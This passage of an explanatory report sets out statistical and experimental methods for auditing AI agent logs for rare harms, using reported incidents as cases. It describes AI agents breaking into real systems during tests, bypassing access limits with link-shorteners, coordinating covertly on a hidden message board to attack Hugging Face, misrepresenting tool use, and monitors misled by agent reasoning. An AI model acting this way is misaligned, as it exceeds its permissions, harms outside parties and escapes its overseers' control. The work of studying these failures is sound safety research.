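When a search of 481 million transcripts finds nothing new, the strength of the evidence for safety depends much more on what the transcripts contain than on how many there are.

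### When a search finds nothing

Suppose an auditor reads n independent runs, would recognize any harmful one, and finds none. If the true harm rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. At 95 percent confidence, the auditor can rule out every rate that would make the result less than 5 percent likely. Setting e^(−np) = 0.05 gives np = ln 20, or almost exactly 3, so the upper bound on the harm rate is

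3/n.

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

A real search misses some cases. If its recall is r, the probability that a given run is harmful and that the search finds it is p × r. The bound then applies to p × r, and dividing by the recall gives

p ≤ 3/(n × r).

The auditor may also want to know how many harmful runs the logs themselves could still contain. If there are k of them and the search catches each one independently with probability r, it misses all of them with probability (1 − r)ᵏ. The auditor can rule out any k that makes this probability less than 5 percent.

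Anthropic's wider search found no incident worse than the four it already knew about. For incidents of that kind, the two calculations give the following results at 95 percent confidence:

| Recall of the search | Upper bound on the rate | Most cases the search could have overlooked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 1 in 160 million | 0 |
| 80% | 1 in 128 million | 1 |
| 47% | 1 in 75 million | 4 |
| 10% | 1 in 16 million | 28 |

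Poor recall weakens the bound on the rate surprisingly little. Even a search that misses nine cases out of ten would put the rate below one in 16 million. Poor recall matters more for the historical record, because a history with 28 undiscovered break-ins would be very different from one with none.

The overall recall of a search with several stages is the product of the recall at each stage. If the filter passes 90 percent of harmful transcripts and the reader recognizes 80 percent of those, the search finds 72 percent (0.9 × 0.8). Transcripts that never enter the search, like the ones Anthropic missed in July, reduce recall further. A better reader would not have found the January incident, because the reader never received that transcript.

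Anthropic's filter probably suited its purpose, because a model can hardly attack a system over the internet without an address appearing somewhere in the transcript. But the filter could be useless for a different criterion. If Anthropic later wanted to know how often its models had falsified test results, the relevant transcripts could be anywhere among the roughly 472 million that the filter discarded, because a model can falsify results without internet access. The company would have to filter the whole collection again by some other sign, and it would learn almost nothing from the earlier result.

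### Finding four out of four again

The wider search found all four known incidents, which seems to show that its recall was high. But a search with recall r finds four out of four with probability r⁴, and this is still 5 percent when r = 0.47. At 95 percent confidence, then, the result is compatible with a recall as low as 47 percent. That is where the third row of the table comes from. (An auditor who uses this recall together with a 95 percent bound on the rate has two chances to be wrong, so the combined confidence is only about 90 percent.)

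More test cases would help. A search would have to find 29 out of 29 known cases to show that its recall is at least 90 percent, and 59 out of 59 to show that it is at least 95 percent.

A bigger difficulty is that the known cases are the ones somebody had found, so they are not a random sample of all cases. All four occurred in capture-the-flag exercises from the same outside partner. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and Anthropic saw no attempt by the models to hide what they had done. The company also knew about all four cases when it set up the wider search.

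Suppose the logs contain ten incidents, four obvious enough for any search to find and six so subtle that every search would miss them. A second search would find the same four as the first, so it would seem to have perfect recall when its true recall was 40 percent. A third search of the same kind would be no more informative.

An auditor might try to estimate recall by reading a random sample of the discarded transcripts. This works when harm is fairly common, but not when it occurs in one transcript in a million. If people read 10,000 of the 472 million discarded transcripts and found no harm, the rule of three would put the harm rate among them below 3 in 10,000, which would still allow for about 140,000 harmful transcripts.

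Planting test cases is more practical. People who haven't seen the search instructions could write or stage a few dozen harmful transcripts and mix them in with the real logs. Some should be short, some should show the agent concealing its actions, and some should have no written reasoning. The share that the search finds estimates its recall for harm that resembles the planted cases. Its recall for kinds of harm that those people didn't think of remains a guess.

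### Which runs belong in the denominator

Six harmful runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Seven in 481 million is about one in 69 million. The second rate is about 2,900 times lower than the first, even though it is based on one more harmful run.

The second rate is lower mostly because the wider search added transcripts from settings where a break-in of this kind was impossible or would have served no purpose, not because the models became safer. Some of the difference may also come from the unit of counting. If an agent hands parts of its task to ten subagents, one run could leave eleven transcripts.

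The same thing happens in the toy case. The old coding agent's ten harmful sessions are 0.1 percent of all sessions, 1 percent of the blocked sessions and 20 percent of the sessions in which it used the outside service. If the company added a million sessions in which the agent only summarized emails, the overall rate would fall to about 0.001 percent, but customers whose sessions get blocked would be in as much danger as before.

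The contrast is even sharper in another set of tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses a capture-the-flag test of Claude Mythos 5 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that had deliberately given the model internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations.

| Runs counted | Harmful | Total | Rate |
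| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK tests of Mythos 5 with internet access | 9 | 43 | 1 in 5 |
| Anthropic's cybersecurity tests with possible access | 6 | 141,006 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Transcripts passed on by the filter | 7 | 9.2 million | 1 in 1.3 million |
| All transcripts in the wider search | 7 | 481 million | 1 in 69 million |

The first row uses a looser criterion, since an action can be unsanctioned without being a break-in. It also covers a single model, while the others average over many. But the looser criterion alone seems unlikely to explain the almost 5,000-fold difference between the first two rows. Most of the 141,006 runs probably didn't give the model both the ability and an incentive to attack something real.

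Each of these rates is correct for its own population, so the auditor has to decide what the rate is for. If Anthropic wanted to predict how many incidents another 141,006 tests would produce, with the same mix of tasks, models and misconfigurations, one in 23,500 would be the right rate. If it wanted to know what a model does when it has an open connection, no legitimate way to finish its task and no instruction about which systems are off limits, it would have to count only runs that met those conditions. If there were 600 such runs, the rate would be one in 100.

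A company that wants to look safe can lower its reported rate by counting more runs, so a safety criterion that limits a rate should state which runs count before anyone searches the logs. Anthropic reported how much it had searched and what it had found, and did not present its totals as rates. That is the better way to report a search that was designed to cover as wide a range of runs as possible.

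### Runs that aren't independent

The rule of three also assumes that runs are independent. Four of the six harmful runs in Anthropic's first search came from the same exercise, in which the fictional target had nearly the same name as a real company. Given the similar names and an open connection, it isn't surprising that Claude Opus 4.7 made the same mistake four times, so for most purposes these runs are closer to one event than to four.

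Groups of similar runs also make a clean result less convincing. Suppose none of the 141,006 runs had been harmful, and they came from 1,410 exercises with 100 runs each. If the runs were independent, the upper bound on the share of harmful runs would be about 0.002 percent. If all the runs of an exercise always had the same outcome, the auditor would have only 1,410 independent observations, and the bound would be about 0.2 percent.

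For cases in between, statisticians often use the approximation

effective number of runs = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ),

where m is the number of runs per group and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two runs in the same group. A correlation of just 0.1 reduces the 141,006 runs to about 12,900. The groups may also be larger than they look. All four of Anthropic's incidents came from exercises by one partner, so a single misunderstanding about internet access could affect every exercise that the partner supplied.

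Events can also cluster in time. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic's tests led to 20 visa applications on a real US government website, one in May and 19 in August. An auditor who counted one application at the end of July and treated the runs as independent would have expected, at 95 percent confidence, no more than about five in a comparable amount of further testing. A company that runs a single unsuitable task many times can easily produce such a jump.

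In OpenAI's case, the runs affected one another directly. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work independently on a very difficult cybersecurity test. Roughly 1,200 of them found one another on a hidden message board, and about 700 eventually joined the attack on Hugging Face.

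One could count that as 700 harmful runs or as one harmful event, but neither count gives a useful rate. If an agent attacks because other agents have shown it how, its probability of causing harm depends on what is happening in the other runs and can rise from negligible to substantial within days. An auditor who had read only runs from before the agents found the board could have computed a very low upper bound on the probability of harm, but that bound would have been little use for predicting harm the following week.

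### The same transcripts, read twice

Between July and September, Anthropic changed its mind about what the first three incidents meant. The transcripts were the same.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of *alignment* (how well a model's behavior matches what its developers intend). The models had been told that they were in a simulation, and their written reasoning often described the real systems they encountered as part of it, so Anthropic concluded that they had arguably made a reasonable mistake. It was also somewhat encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped its attack after realizing that the target was real.

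In September, Anthropic concluded that the models had shown two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness in pursuit of the task. Anthropic also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what the models had said.

One experiment shows why the reasoning was a poor guide. Anthropic took the outputs that Claude Mythos 5 received during its run and showed them one at a time, without context, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79 percent of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. In the original run, the model clearly acknowledged such evidence only three times, or for about 1 percent of its actions. The model could recognize the evidence but rarely did so while working on the task.

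The fact that the newest model stopped its attack also became less encouraging. When Anthropic restarted the model near the point where it had stopped, it stopped again within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time, so the recorded run may just have been lucky.

A criterion that refers to what an agent did is much easier to apply to old logs than one that refers to why the agent did it. Under a rule against breaking into real systems, the first three incidents were violations whether an auditor accepted Anthropic's July account or its September account. Under a rule against misaligned behavior, an auditor who accepted the July account might have counted none of them, while one who accepted the September account would have counted all three.

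A model that reads transcripts can make the same mistake as the people did in July. Anthropic tested one of its offline monitors, which review transcripts after the fact, on the three incidents:

| Incident | What the monitor did |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Flagged about 50% of the actions during the attack |
| Claude Mythos 5, with its reasoning | Flagged about 1% of actions, so it would probably have missed the incident |
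| Claude Mythos 5, without its reasoning | Flagged about 50% of actions |
| Internal research model | Flagged the incident, but probably only because the model wrote that it had caused harm |

Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to classify the systems as simulated and the actions as harmless. Removing the reasoning from the transcripts solved that problem, but would probably have made the monitor miss the research model's incident, since nothing in that model's tool calls or their results triggered a flag. An auditor would do better to run the monitor twice on each transcript, with and without the agent's reasoning, and examine anything that either run flags.

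Anthropic's wider search did find the Mythos 5 incident, so its reader avoided this error at least once. But the monitor's failure undermines the calculation of how many cases a search could have missed, because that calculation assumed the reader's errors are independent. If an explanation causes the reader to miss one case, it will probably have the same effect in every transcript where it appears, so the search could miss a hundred such cases as easily as one.

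### OpenAI's review

OpenAI had been monitoring its agents for months before the Hugging Face incident. AiNews reports that one of OpenAI's models reviewed tens of millions of runs by internal coding agents over about five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many because OpenAI's testers had deliberately provoked the behavior. None reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming.

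If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, the rule of three puts the rate of top-level alerts below about one in 7 million. That low rate is consistent with the later attack but gave no warning of it. The monitor had reviewed coding work, while the attack came from cybersecurity tests and was mainly the work of a new research model.

A security alert prompted OpenAI's retrospective review. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an automated system detected unusual activity on July 19 involving the credentials of an internal server for software packages. Investigators traced the activity to OpenAI's own agents and connected it to the Hugging Face attack the next day.

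They then worked backward through the records. The earliest event in OpenAI's timeline is from May 12, when an agent in a training run left a note on the server asking other agents for a missing file. In late May, one team noticed an agent using the message board and gaining forbidden internet access. But the leaders who dealt with the server's outage in early July didn't realize what the agents had been doing. They had the server rebuilt, which happened to erase the board, and by July 8 the agents had created another.

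The first evidence was more than two months old when the alert went off, and some employees had seen part of it. But OpenAI lacked a criterion that would have made anyone treat it as urgent.

The review covered training runs as well as tests. Reviewers used models to examine the agents' reasoning, actions and final outputs, and improved those models' recall for the kinds of behavior seen in the incident. They found that two of these behaviors, probing the limits of the environment and communicating with other agents without authorization, had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model responsible for the incident.

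Adjusting a search with hindsight is sensible if the aim is to find similar incidents. But it makes good performance on this incident weak evidence about other kinds of harm, for the same reason that finding all four known cases was weak evidence for Anthropic.

OpenAI's review also shows that harm can be heavily concentrated in a small share of tasks. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of OpenAI's models had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22 percent of all the tasks, but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as any other task. An auditor who sampled runs evenly across tasks would mostly have examined runs from the tasks that mattered least.

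Fortune (2026) criticized OpenAI for not preserving about 10 percent of the agents' activity logs and for not giving the outside investigators access to the model mainly responsible for the attack. If the missing logs were a random tenth, recall could be at most 90 percent, and dividing an upper bound by 0.9 to correct for them would raise it by only about 11 percent. But nobody can tell from the remaining logs whether the missing ones were typical. If they came mostly from the busiest days of the attack, they could contain a large share of what happened.

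In early September, after a further incident, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was developing a framework for disclosing misalignment it finds during training, testing and use, and planned to publish it within weeks. Some safety researchers doubted that a voluntary framework would be enough. Fortune also reported that the written reasoning of OpenAI's new Astra model reveals much less about possible misbehavior than its predecessor's did. If so, a reader that relies on written reasoning will have lower recall on Astra's transcripts, even if it did well on the older ones.

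### Looking for milder harm

Anthropic's September report had said only that there was no other case of similar or worse severity. In October, it published a set of less severe cases. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action on real websites and servers:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
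- submitting a sensitive form that the model should not have submitted;
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token;
- using link-shortening services to evade the limits of a tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the real-world impact was minimal and that the cases were much less serious than the four break-ins.

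*Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic found most of the workarounds through the review it began in July. Anthropic extended that review to tests in which it had deliberately given Claude internet access, and looked for anything as severe as the earlier incidents. It found nothing that severe, so it searched for milder cases and found some. A search that finds no severe harm therefore doesn't rule out plenty of lesser harm in the same logs, and a later criterion may well set a lower threshold than the search did.

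As Rijo points out, the October report gives neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts reviewed. Nobody outside the company can therefore use it to calculate a rate or tell whether a limit was exceeded. When the report came out, Anthropic was still examining a much larger pool of lower-risk transcripts, its employees' use of Claude, and training environments with internet access.

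### Past incidents and future models

The searches are good evidence about particular past events. They showed that four break-ins happened. They also support a weaker claim, that Anthropic's stored transcripts probably don't contain many more break-ins that look like those four. This evidence is useful to the organizations whose systems the models might have entered, and to anyone deciding how urgently to fix the test environments.

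Certifying a product would take more evidence, even if the model stayed the same, because both companies ran these tests without the safeguards that their customers get. OpenAI notes that its models also lacked the usual system prompts and automatic reviews. Anthropic ran its safeguards on the three main transcripts and found that the filters that normally block cyberattacks would have stopped all three incidents, and a separate check on Claude Code's actions would have stopped two. The product's rate of break-ins could therefore be far lower than the rate in the tests. The tests could also underestimate harms that arise only in ordinary use.

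Old transcripts may lead an auditor to underestimate or overestimate the danger of a new model. In Anthropic's simulated version of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 21 to 39 percent for four older models, from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8. An auditor who judged Mythos 5 by those models would have underestimated the danger by a factor of two to four. Judging Mythos 5.1 by Mythos 5 would then have led to an overestimate, because the rate for Mythos 5.1 was 33 percent. The automated program that ran the exercise tried to provoke such actions, so the absolute rates are probably too high, but the differences between models are still informative.

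Even a model with no recorded misbehavior may misbehave after further training. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, none of the eight production models that Anthropic tested attacked the simulated site. Anthropic also tested a variant of Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained on tasks that encourage cheating, and this variant attacked the site in 38 percent of runs.

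## How can an auditor fill the gaps that logs leave?

An auditor can fill a gap in the logs by making a trial run, called a *probe*. Suppose again that the old coding agent never used the outside service, which the new agent will use in 5 percent of sessions. More logs from the old agent wouldn't fill this gap, but a hundred probes in which some agent uses the service might.

### Choosing the probes

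Ordinary sessions of the new agent are the simplest probes, but 90 percent of them are not blocked, and the logs already cover such sessions well. Li and colleagues developed a method called CAD (Flow-Constrained Audit Design) that steers probes toward behavior that will be common in the new agent but is rare in the logs.

Write d(s, a) for the new agent's occupancy and q(s, a) for the occupancy in the logs and probes combined. CAD chooses probes that minimize

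Ψ = Σ d(s, a)² / q(s, a).

Ψ is the average ratio used earlier to measure coverage, with the probes now included. It grows without limit as q approaches zero for anything the new agent does. Li and colleagues prove that if the probe policy is fixed and the occupancy estimates are accurate enough, the mean squared error of the final estimate is at most a constant times Ψ/n, where n is the total number of runs.

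The auditor can't pick any occupancy that would make Ψ small, because a probe has to obey the environment. Whatever a coding agent does, only 10 percent of its sessions are blocked. An agent that is supposed to try something on a customer's server must first get into the server. A balance equation for each state expresses this:

Σ x(s, a) = (1 − γ) × d₀(s) + γ × Σ x(s′, a′) × P(s | s′, a′).

Here x is the probe's occupancy, d₀(s) is the probability of starting in state s, P is the probability of moving to s from an earlier state and action, and γ is the discount factor. The left side adds up all visits to s, and the right side adds starts in s to arrivals from earlier states. Every x that satisfies these equations is the occupancy of some policy, which the auditor recovers by dividing x(s, a) by the sum of x over all actions in s. The problem is also *convex*, so a solver can't get stuck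 at a local optimum that is worse than the best solution.

At first the auditor knows neither P nor the new agent's occupancy, so CAD works in rounds:

1. Estimate from all the data so far how the environment responds to each action.
2. Calculate where the new agent would go in that estimated environment.
3. Find the probe occupancy that makes Ψ smallest, given the data already collected.
4. Run the matching probe policy, add its runs to the data and start again.

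Li and colleagues use three rounds. They then reweight all the logs and probes by occupancy ratios to estimate the new agent's performance.

With 1,000 probes in the toy case, the best design is an agent that always uses the service when blocked. It would use the service about 100 times, compared with about 50 times in 1,000 sessions of the new agent. If 20 of the 100 uses are harmful, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that the true share of harmful uses is at least 13.6 percent. The new agent's harm rate is then at least 0.05 × 0.136, or about 0.7 percent, above the company's limit of 0.5 percent.

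### How well the probes worked

Li and colleagues tested CAD on three tasks. In Gridworld, an agent has to get around a wall to reach a goal in a grid of 15 squares. The logged policy moves mostly at random with a bias to the left, so it rarely gets past the wall, while the target policy heads for the goal. In LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft has to land. The target policy differs from the logged one only at low altitude, where it sometimes fires a side engine and the spacecraft drifts into situations the logs rarely contain.

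The third test came closest to a safety audit. The logs were recordings of human drivers from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, the target was a driving policy trained by reinforcement learning, and the score penalized leaving the road or overlapping another object. The probes ran in a simulator built on the recorded traffic.

The table gives typical errors (root mean squared) for some of the settings. The true value was about 3 in Gridworld and 14 in LunarLander.

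| Task | Logged runs | Probes | Logs only | Random probes | Target policy as probe | CAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gridworld | 100 | 5 | 2.97 | 2.91 | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| Gridworld | 100 | 100 | 2.97 | 1.57 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| LunarLander | 1,000 | 200 | 11.0 | 13.6 | 7.4 | 4.9 |
| Driving | 1,000 | 50 | 0.038 | 0.031 | 0.023 | 0.011 |
| Driving | 1,000 | 200 | 0.039 | 0.025 | 0.014 | 0.014 |

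In Gridworld, the estimate from logs alone had an error about as large as the true value, and using 500 logged runs instead of 100 only reduced the error to 2.4. Five well-chosen probes reduced it to 0.3. The advantage of chosen probes over running the target policy mostly disappeared once there were many probes, and in one driving setting, running the target policy did slightly better than CAD. Designing probes is therefore useful mainly when each run is expensive or dangerous.

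### Probing without a criterion

Ψ contains no reward or cost, so an auditor can design and run the probes before anyone has written a rule to check. The same runs then help the auditor check behavior against any later rule about recorded states and actions.

Because CAD does not target a particular rule, many of its probes may be irrelevant to the rule an auditor later applies. If the new agent does ten things that the old one never did, all equally often, and the later rule concerns one of them, CAD would spread its probes over all ten. About nine tenths of those probes would provide no information relevant to the rule, whereas an auditor who already had the rule could use every probe on the relevant action. CAD also gives few probes to behavior that is rare under the target policy, even though a rare action might do the most harm.

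The auditor must also know the probability that the target policy takes each action in each state. A company can therefore use CAD to examine an agent it plans to deploy next month if it already has the model, but not to prepare for an agent that nobody has built. The three tasks had at most 25 kinds of action and, after grouping, at most 160 kinds of situation, and none involved a language model.

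CAD also produces an estimate, not a certificate. Li and colleagues prove an error bound for the full procedure, but one term alone exceeds a billion with the settings they used in Gridworld. They note that for continuous states, which the other two tasks have, the bound doesn't account for using the same logs both to group situations and to estimate the result. An auditor who needs a certificate could still use CAD to decide which runs to make, then apply a simpler bound to the outcomes, as in the calculation with 20 harmful uses out of 100.

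### Restarting in the middle of a run

A probe that starts at the beginning of a session has only a 10 percent chance of being blocked. If the company saved snapshots of its environment, the auditor can start at the block instead by *resampling*, which means restarting a model from a point in a recorded run to see what else it might have done. The logs contain 1,000 blocked sessions, so the auditor can restart the new agent once from each.

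The next table compares ways to use 1,000 new runs, assuming that 20 percent of uses are harmful and that both agents get blocked equally often.

| New runs | Uses of the service | Standard error of the new agent's harm rate (percentage points) | Harmful runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old agent, full sessions | 0 | No estimate possible | 0 |
| New agent, full sessions | 50 | 0.28 | 10 |
| CAD probe, full sessions | 100 | 0.20 | 20 |
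| New agent, restarted where the old one was blocked | 500 | 0.09 | 100 |
| Forced use of the service at those points | 1,000 | 0.07 | 200 |

The most informative runs are also the most harmful, so an auditor would want to carry them out where they can't hurt anyone.

Restarting helps even more when harm takes several unlikely steps. Suppose an agent has to find a password, try it on another system and then delete something there, and each step has a 1 percent chance of following the one before. One run in a million then ends in harm, and 30,000 ordinary runs have a 3 percent chance of including such a case. If the auditor can restart runs, the agent would find a password in about 100 of the first 10,000. Another 10,000 runs, restarted from those 100 points, would include about 100 in which the agent tries the password, and 10,000 restarted from there would include about 100 deletions. Multiplying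 the three shares gives the rate of one in a million, with an error of perhaps 20 percent if the restart points are reasonably varied. But this works only once somebody has written the criterion, because the auditor has to know which steps lead to the harm.

Restarts also let an auditor answer questions that no amount of passive logging could. For example, Ray's two systems look the same until a gate blocks them, but an auditor can tell them apart by restarting both from a block.

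The method has two weaknesses. Restarting a run requires the files, servers and accounts as they were at the restart point, but an ordinary log contains only what the agent saw of them. Restart points taken from the old agent's runs also may not be typical of the new agent's runs.

### Rerunning Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports many reruns started from the transcripts of the break-ins it examines. When a rerun lasted more than one turn, a Claude model simulated the outside systems by writing the tools' replies.

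In the log, the internal research model stopped its attack on a real company, but it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of reruns. It is hard to say how much worse the model is than the log suggests. If it has a separate 5.5 percent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it has a 90 percent chance of stopping within 400. But if the reasoning that leads it to continue once also leads it to continue the next time, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth, and reruns of only ten actions are too short to show it.

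Anthropic also edited the transcripts before restarting, to find out what the models' conduct depended on:

| Model | Edit | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Evidence of a real system, such as certificate details | Said the target might be real in 88% of reruns instead of 11%, but acted outside the sandbox about 45% of the time either way |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A line stating outright that the host was on the public internet | Never uploaded its malicious package by the original route, though 22% of reruns looked for a simulated route |
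| Claude Opus 4.7 | A domain record showing a business several years old | Acted against the target in 67% of reruns instead of 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A banner saying that access was not permitted | Acted in 23% of reruns, almost always only to read data |
| Internal research model | A fictitious company name in place of the real one | Stopped in 0% of reruns instead of 5.5% |
| Internal research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the setting was real | Stopped in 100% of reruns |

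Clearer evidence that the target was real affected the internal research model. It made almost no difference to what Opus 4.7 did, because Opus 4.7 already believed the target was real and assumed it had permission. For Mythos 5, clearer evidence changed what the model wrote about the target more than what it did, until the evidence was conclusive.

Rerunning the model with changed inputs lets an auditor test criteria written after the logs were recorded. If a new rule said that an agent must stop when it sees a notice forbidding access, the original Opus 4.7 transcripts might contain no such notice, and the auditor couldn't tell from them whether the model would comply. The auditor can test this by adding the notice and rerunning the model. The result applies only to that notice in that place, and different wording might change it.

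Where an auditor restarts a run matters as much as what the auditor edits. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, the model stopped immediately in 90 percent of reruns if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 percent if three of its own turns followed the reminder. A model restarted late in a bad run tends to continue what it was doing, so it may cause harm much more often than it would in a fresh session.

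Anthropic then restarted newer models from the moments just before each attack. Claude Opus 5 held back on the next turn in every rerun of the Mythos 5 transcript, about half of the reruns of the Opus 4.7 transcript, and almost none of the reruns of the internal research model's transcript. Claude Mythos 5.1 held back in roughly 75 to 85 percent of reruns for all three transcripts. An auditor would have preferred Opus 5 if they had only the Mythos 5 transcript, but thought it dangerous if they had only the internal research model's. The reruns also began with another model's actions, which the newer models might never have taken themselves.

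### Rebuilding the situation from the start

In Anthropic's simulated versions of the incidents, each model begins with a clean history, so it doesn't start from another model's mistakes. In the unsolvable hacking exercise, Mythos 5 did severe harm in 82 percent of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 each did so in about a third. In ordinary coding and data tasks that a model could finish only by breaking out of its sandbox, Mythos 5 tried to break out in 59 percent of runs, Opus 5 in 15 percent, and Mythos 5.1 in none.

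These percentages apply only once a model is in such a situation. To get a harm rate for actual use, an auditor needs

harm rate = share of runs with the situation × harm rate in that situation.

Old logs may be good evidence of how often risky conditions occur, and the simulation may be good evidence of how often those conditions lead to harm. If one run in 10,000 combined an unsolvable task with an open connection, and 33 percent of those runs led to harm, about one run in 30,000 would be harmful. Anthropic says that it doesn't know how often the conditions in its exercise arise in deployment, and its attempts to provoke harm probably make the simulated rate of harm too high.

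A deeper reason to doubt the second factor is that in every run where a model did severe harm, it had written that something about the situation was fake. Mythos 5 usually called the whole environment simulated, and otherwise it treated the infrastructure as real but the people as bots or actors. Such beliefs were wrong in the original incidents but correct in the rebuilt ones. A model that attacks only what it correctly takes for a simulation might be harmless in real use, while one that convinces itself a real system is simulated is dangerous. Both would get the same score in this test, however many runs it included. Reruns of real transcripts are better evidence on this point because the early part of the history is genuine.

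Anthropic's testing before release had not predicted the incidents either. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and had no solution within its scope. New runs cover only the situations somebody thinks to create, so they can miss an unforeseen risk just as logs can.

### Simulating a release with old conversations

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) describes a method that doesn't require anyone to invent situations. The company takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last response and has the new model write a replacement. Graders then look for bad behavior in the new responses, and the company uses the rate they find as its forecast for the release. Because the new model produces its own actions, the method doesn't need importance weights or the old model's probabilities.

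The company used about 1.3 million de-identified conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It registered predictions for 20 kinds of undesirable behavior before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, and made retrospective predictions for other models in the GPT-5 series. After each release, it could compare its predictions with the model's actual behavior.

The forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5, and OpenAI notes that errors in the tail can be roughly ten times larger. For behaviors whose frequency changed substantially between models, the forecasts were more accurate than those from deliberately difficult test prompts or from assuming that the old rate would continue.

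If this method estimated the new coding agent's harm rate at 0.3 percent, an error of the median size would put the true rate at 0.2 or 0.45 percent, both within the company's limit. A tenfold underestimate could put it at 3 percent. The published accuracy comes from past forecasts of particular behaviors and may not hold for a new one. It is good enough to help a company decide which version to release or what to investigate first, but not to certify that the agent meets the limit.

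The method did well at finding behavior that wasn't on the original list. In the period studied, OpenAI identified one new kind of misalignment, "calculator hacking", in which a model used a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search. An automated review of the simulated conversations would have found it before release. The simulations placed the new model in situations taken from old logs, so they could reveal the misbehavior even if it had never occurred in those logs.

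The models also had difficulty distinguishing simulated conversations from real ones. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 percent of simulated conversations and 5.4 percent of real ones as evaluations, but it identified traditional tests almost every time. This addresses part of the problem with Anthropic's rebuilt incidents, at least for ordinary conversations.

Agents are harder to simulate because their next observation depends on what they do. OpenAI used 120,000 sessions of its employees' coding agents, which ran on GPT-5.4, to simulate the release of GPT-5.5 inside the company. Another language model imitated the tools, using the original run, the repository as it was at the time, a database of earlier tool calls and their replies, and read-only access to some outside resources. A third model tried to tell real runs from simulated ones. The extra information raised the share of simulated runs that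 passed for the real one from 11.6 percent to 49.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

As a check, OpenAI simulated GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.4's own sessions, and the rates of misbehavior roughly matched the real ones. Any company can run this check on an existing agent before it trusts a simulation of a new one, because it already knows the existing agent's real rates.

OpenAI lists several limits of the method. It can't measure behavior that occurs in fewer than about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a million of them. The forecasts mostly simulate a single response, although early experiments with several turns didn't clearly improve them. Users may also ask a more capable model for different things. OpenAI found that such changes caused less of the error than unrealistic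 simulation did, and that using the most recent conversations helped with them. Some of the graders depend on the model's written reasoning, so they could miss behavior that a future model doesn't write about.

To check for a risk nobody foresaw, the company can keep the regenerated responses and grade them again when a new rule appears. In December, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) described deployment simulation as one approach, along with fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits.

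### Randomizing before the rule exists

These methods all fill gaps in existing logs. A company could also make its agents vary their behavior while they work, and log the probability of each choice. Randomizing something mild, such as whether a stronger model reviews a tool call, carries little risk, but collecting data on a harmful action this way would require an agent to take that action.

If the company knows the safety rule, it can work out how much variation it can afford. In the original toy case, the old agent causes harm in 0.1 percent of sessions and the limit is 0.5 percent. An exploring agent that always uses the outside service when blocked would cause harm in 0.10 × 0.2 = 2 percent of sessions. If the company uses the exploring agent in a share α of sessions, it stays within the limit as long as

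0.1 × (1 − α) + 2 × α ≤ 0.5,

which means α can be up to 21 percent. Over 10,000 sessions, the logs would contain about 250 uses of the service instead of 50.

Research on safe data collection develops this idea for cases where the costs are uncertain. The learner usually starts from a policy it knows to be safe and departs from it only as far as a cautious estimate of the cost allows. This requires a cost function and a limit from the start. Without the rule about private code, the company has no 2 percent figure to put into the formula, and no basis for being more careful with the outside service than with the choice of a text editor. Miryoosefi and Jin's method accepts limits set after exploration, but it doesn't keep the exploration itself within them.

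Still, the company can limit the damage by limiting exploration. Suppose the old agent would never use the service on its own, and the company makes it do so in 29 of the 1,000 blocked sessions, chosen at random. Even if all 29 are harmful under the later rule, they make up only 0.29 percent of all sessions. If all 29 are harmless under the rule, the share of harmful uses is below 10 percent at 95 percent confidence. The new agent, which uses the service in 5 percent of sessions, then has a harm rate below 0.5 percent and meets the limit.

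This works if the worst that can happen in a session is one ordinary violation, but it is a bad idea if the agent could publish every customer's password during one of the 29 sessions. The 29 sessions also cover only one kind of action. Covering 1,000 kinds of unusual action equally well would take 29,000 exploratory sessions, and the company would have to think of all 1,000 kinds first.

A test environment keeps an agent from hurting anyone only if it is fully isolated from real systems. Anthropic's models broke into real systems from environments that were supposed to have no internet access, so an auditor who provokes harmful actions on purpose needs better isolation than those exercises had. To avoid real harm, both companies used a model to imitate the tools in their agent reruns instead of connecting the agents to live systems.

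### Testing the developer's own record

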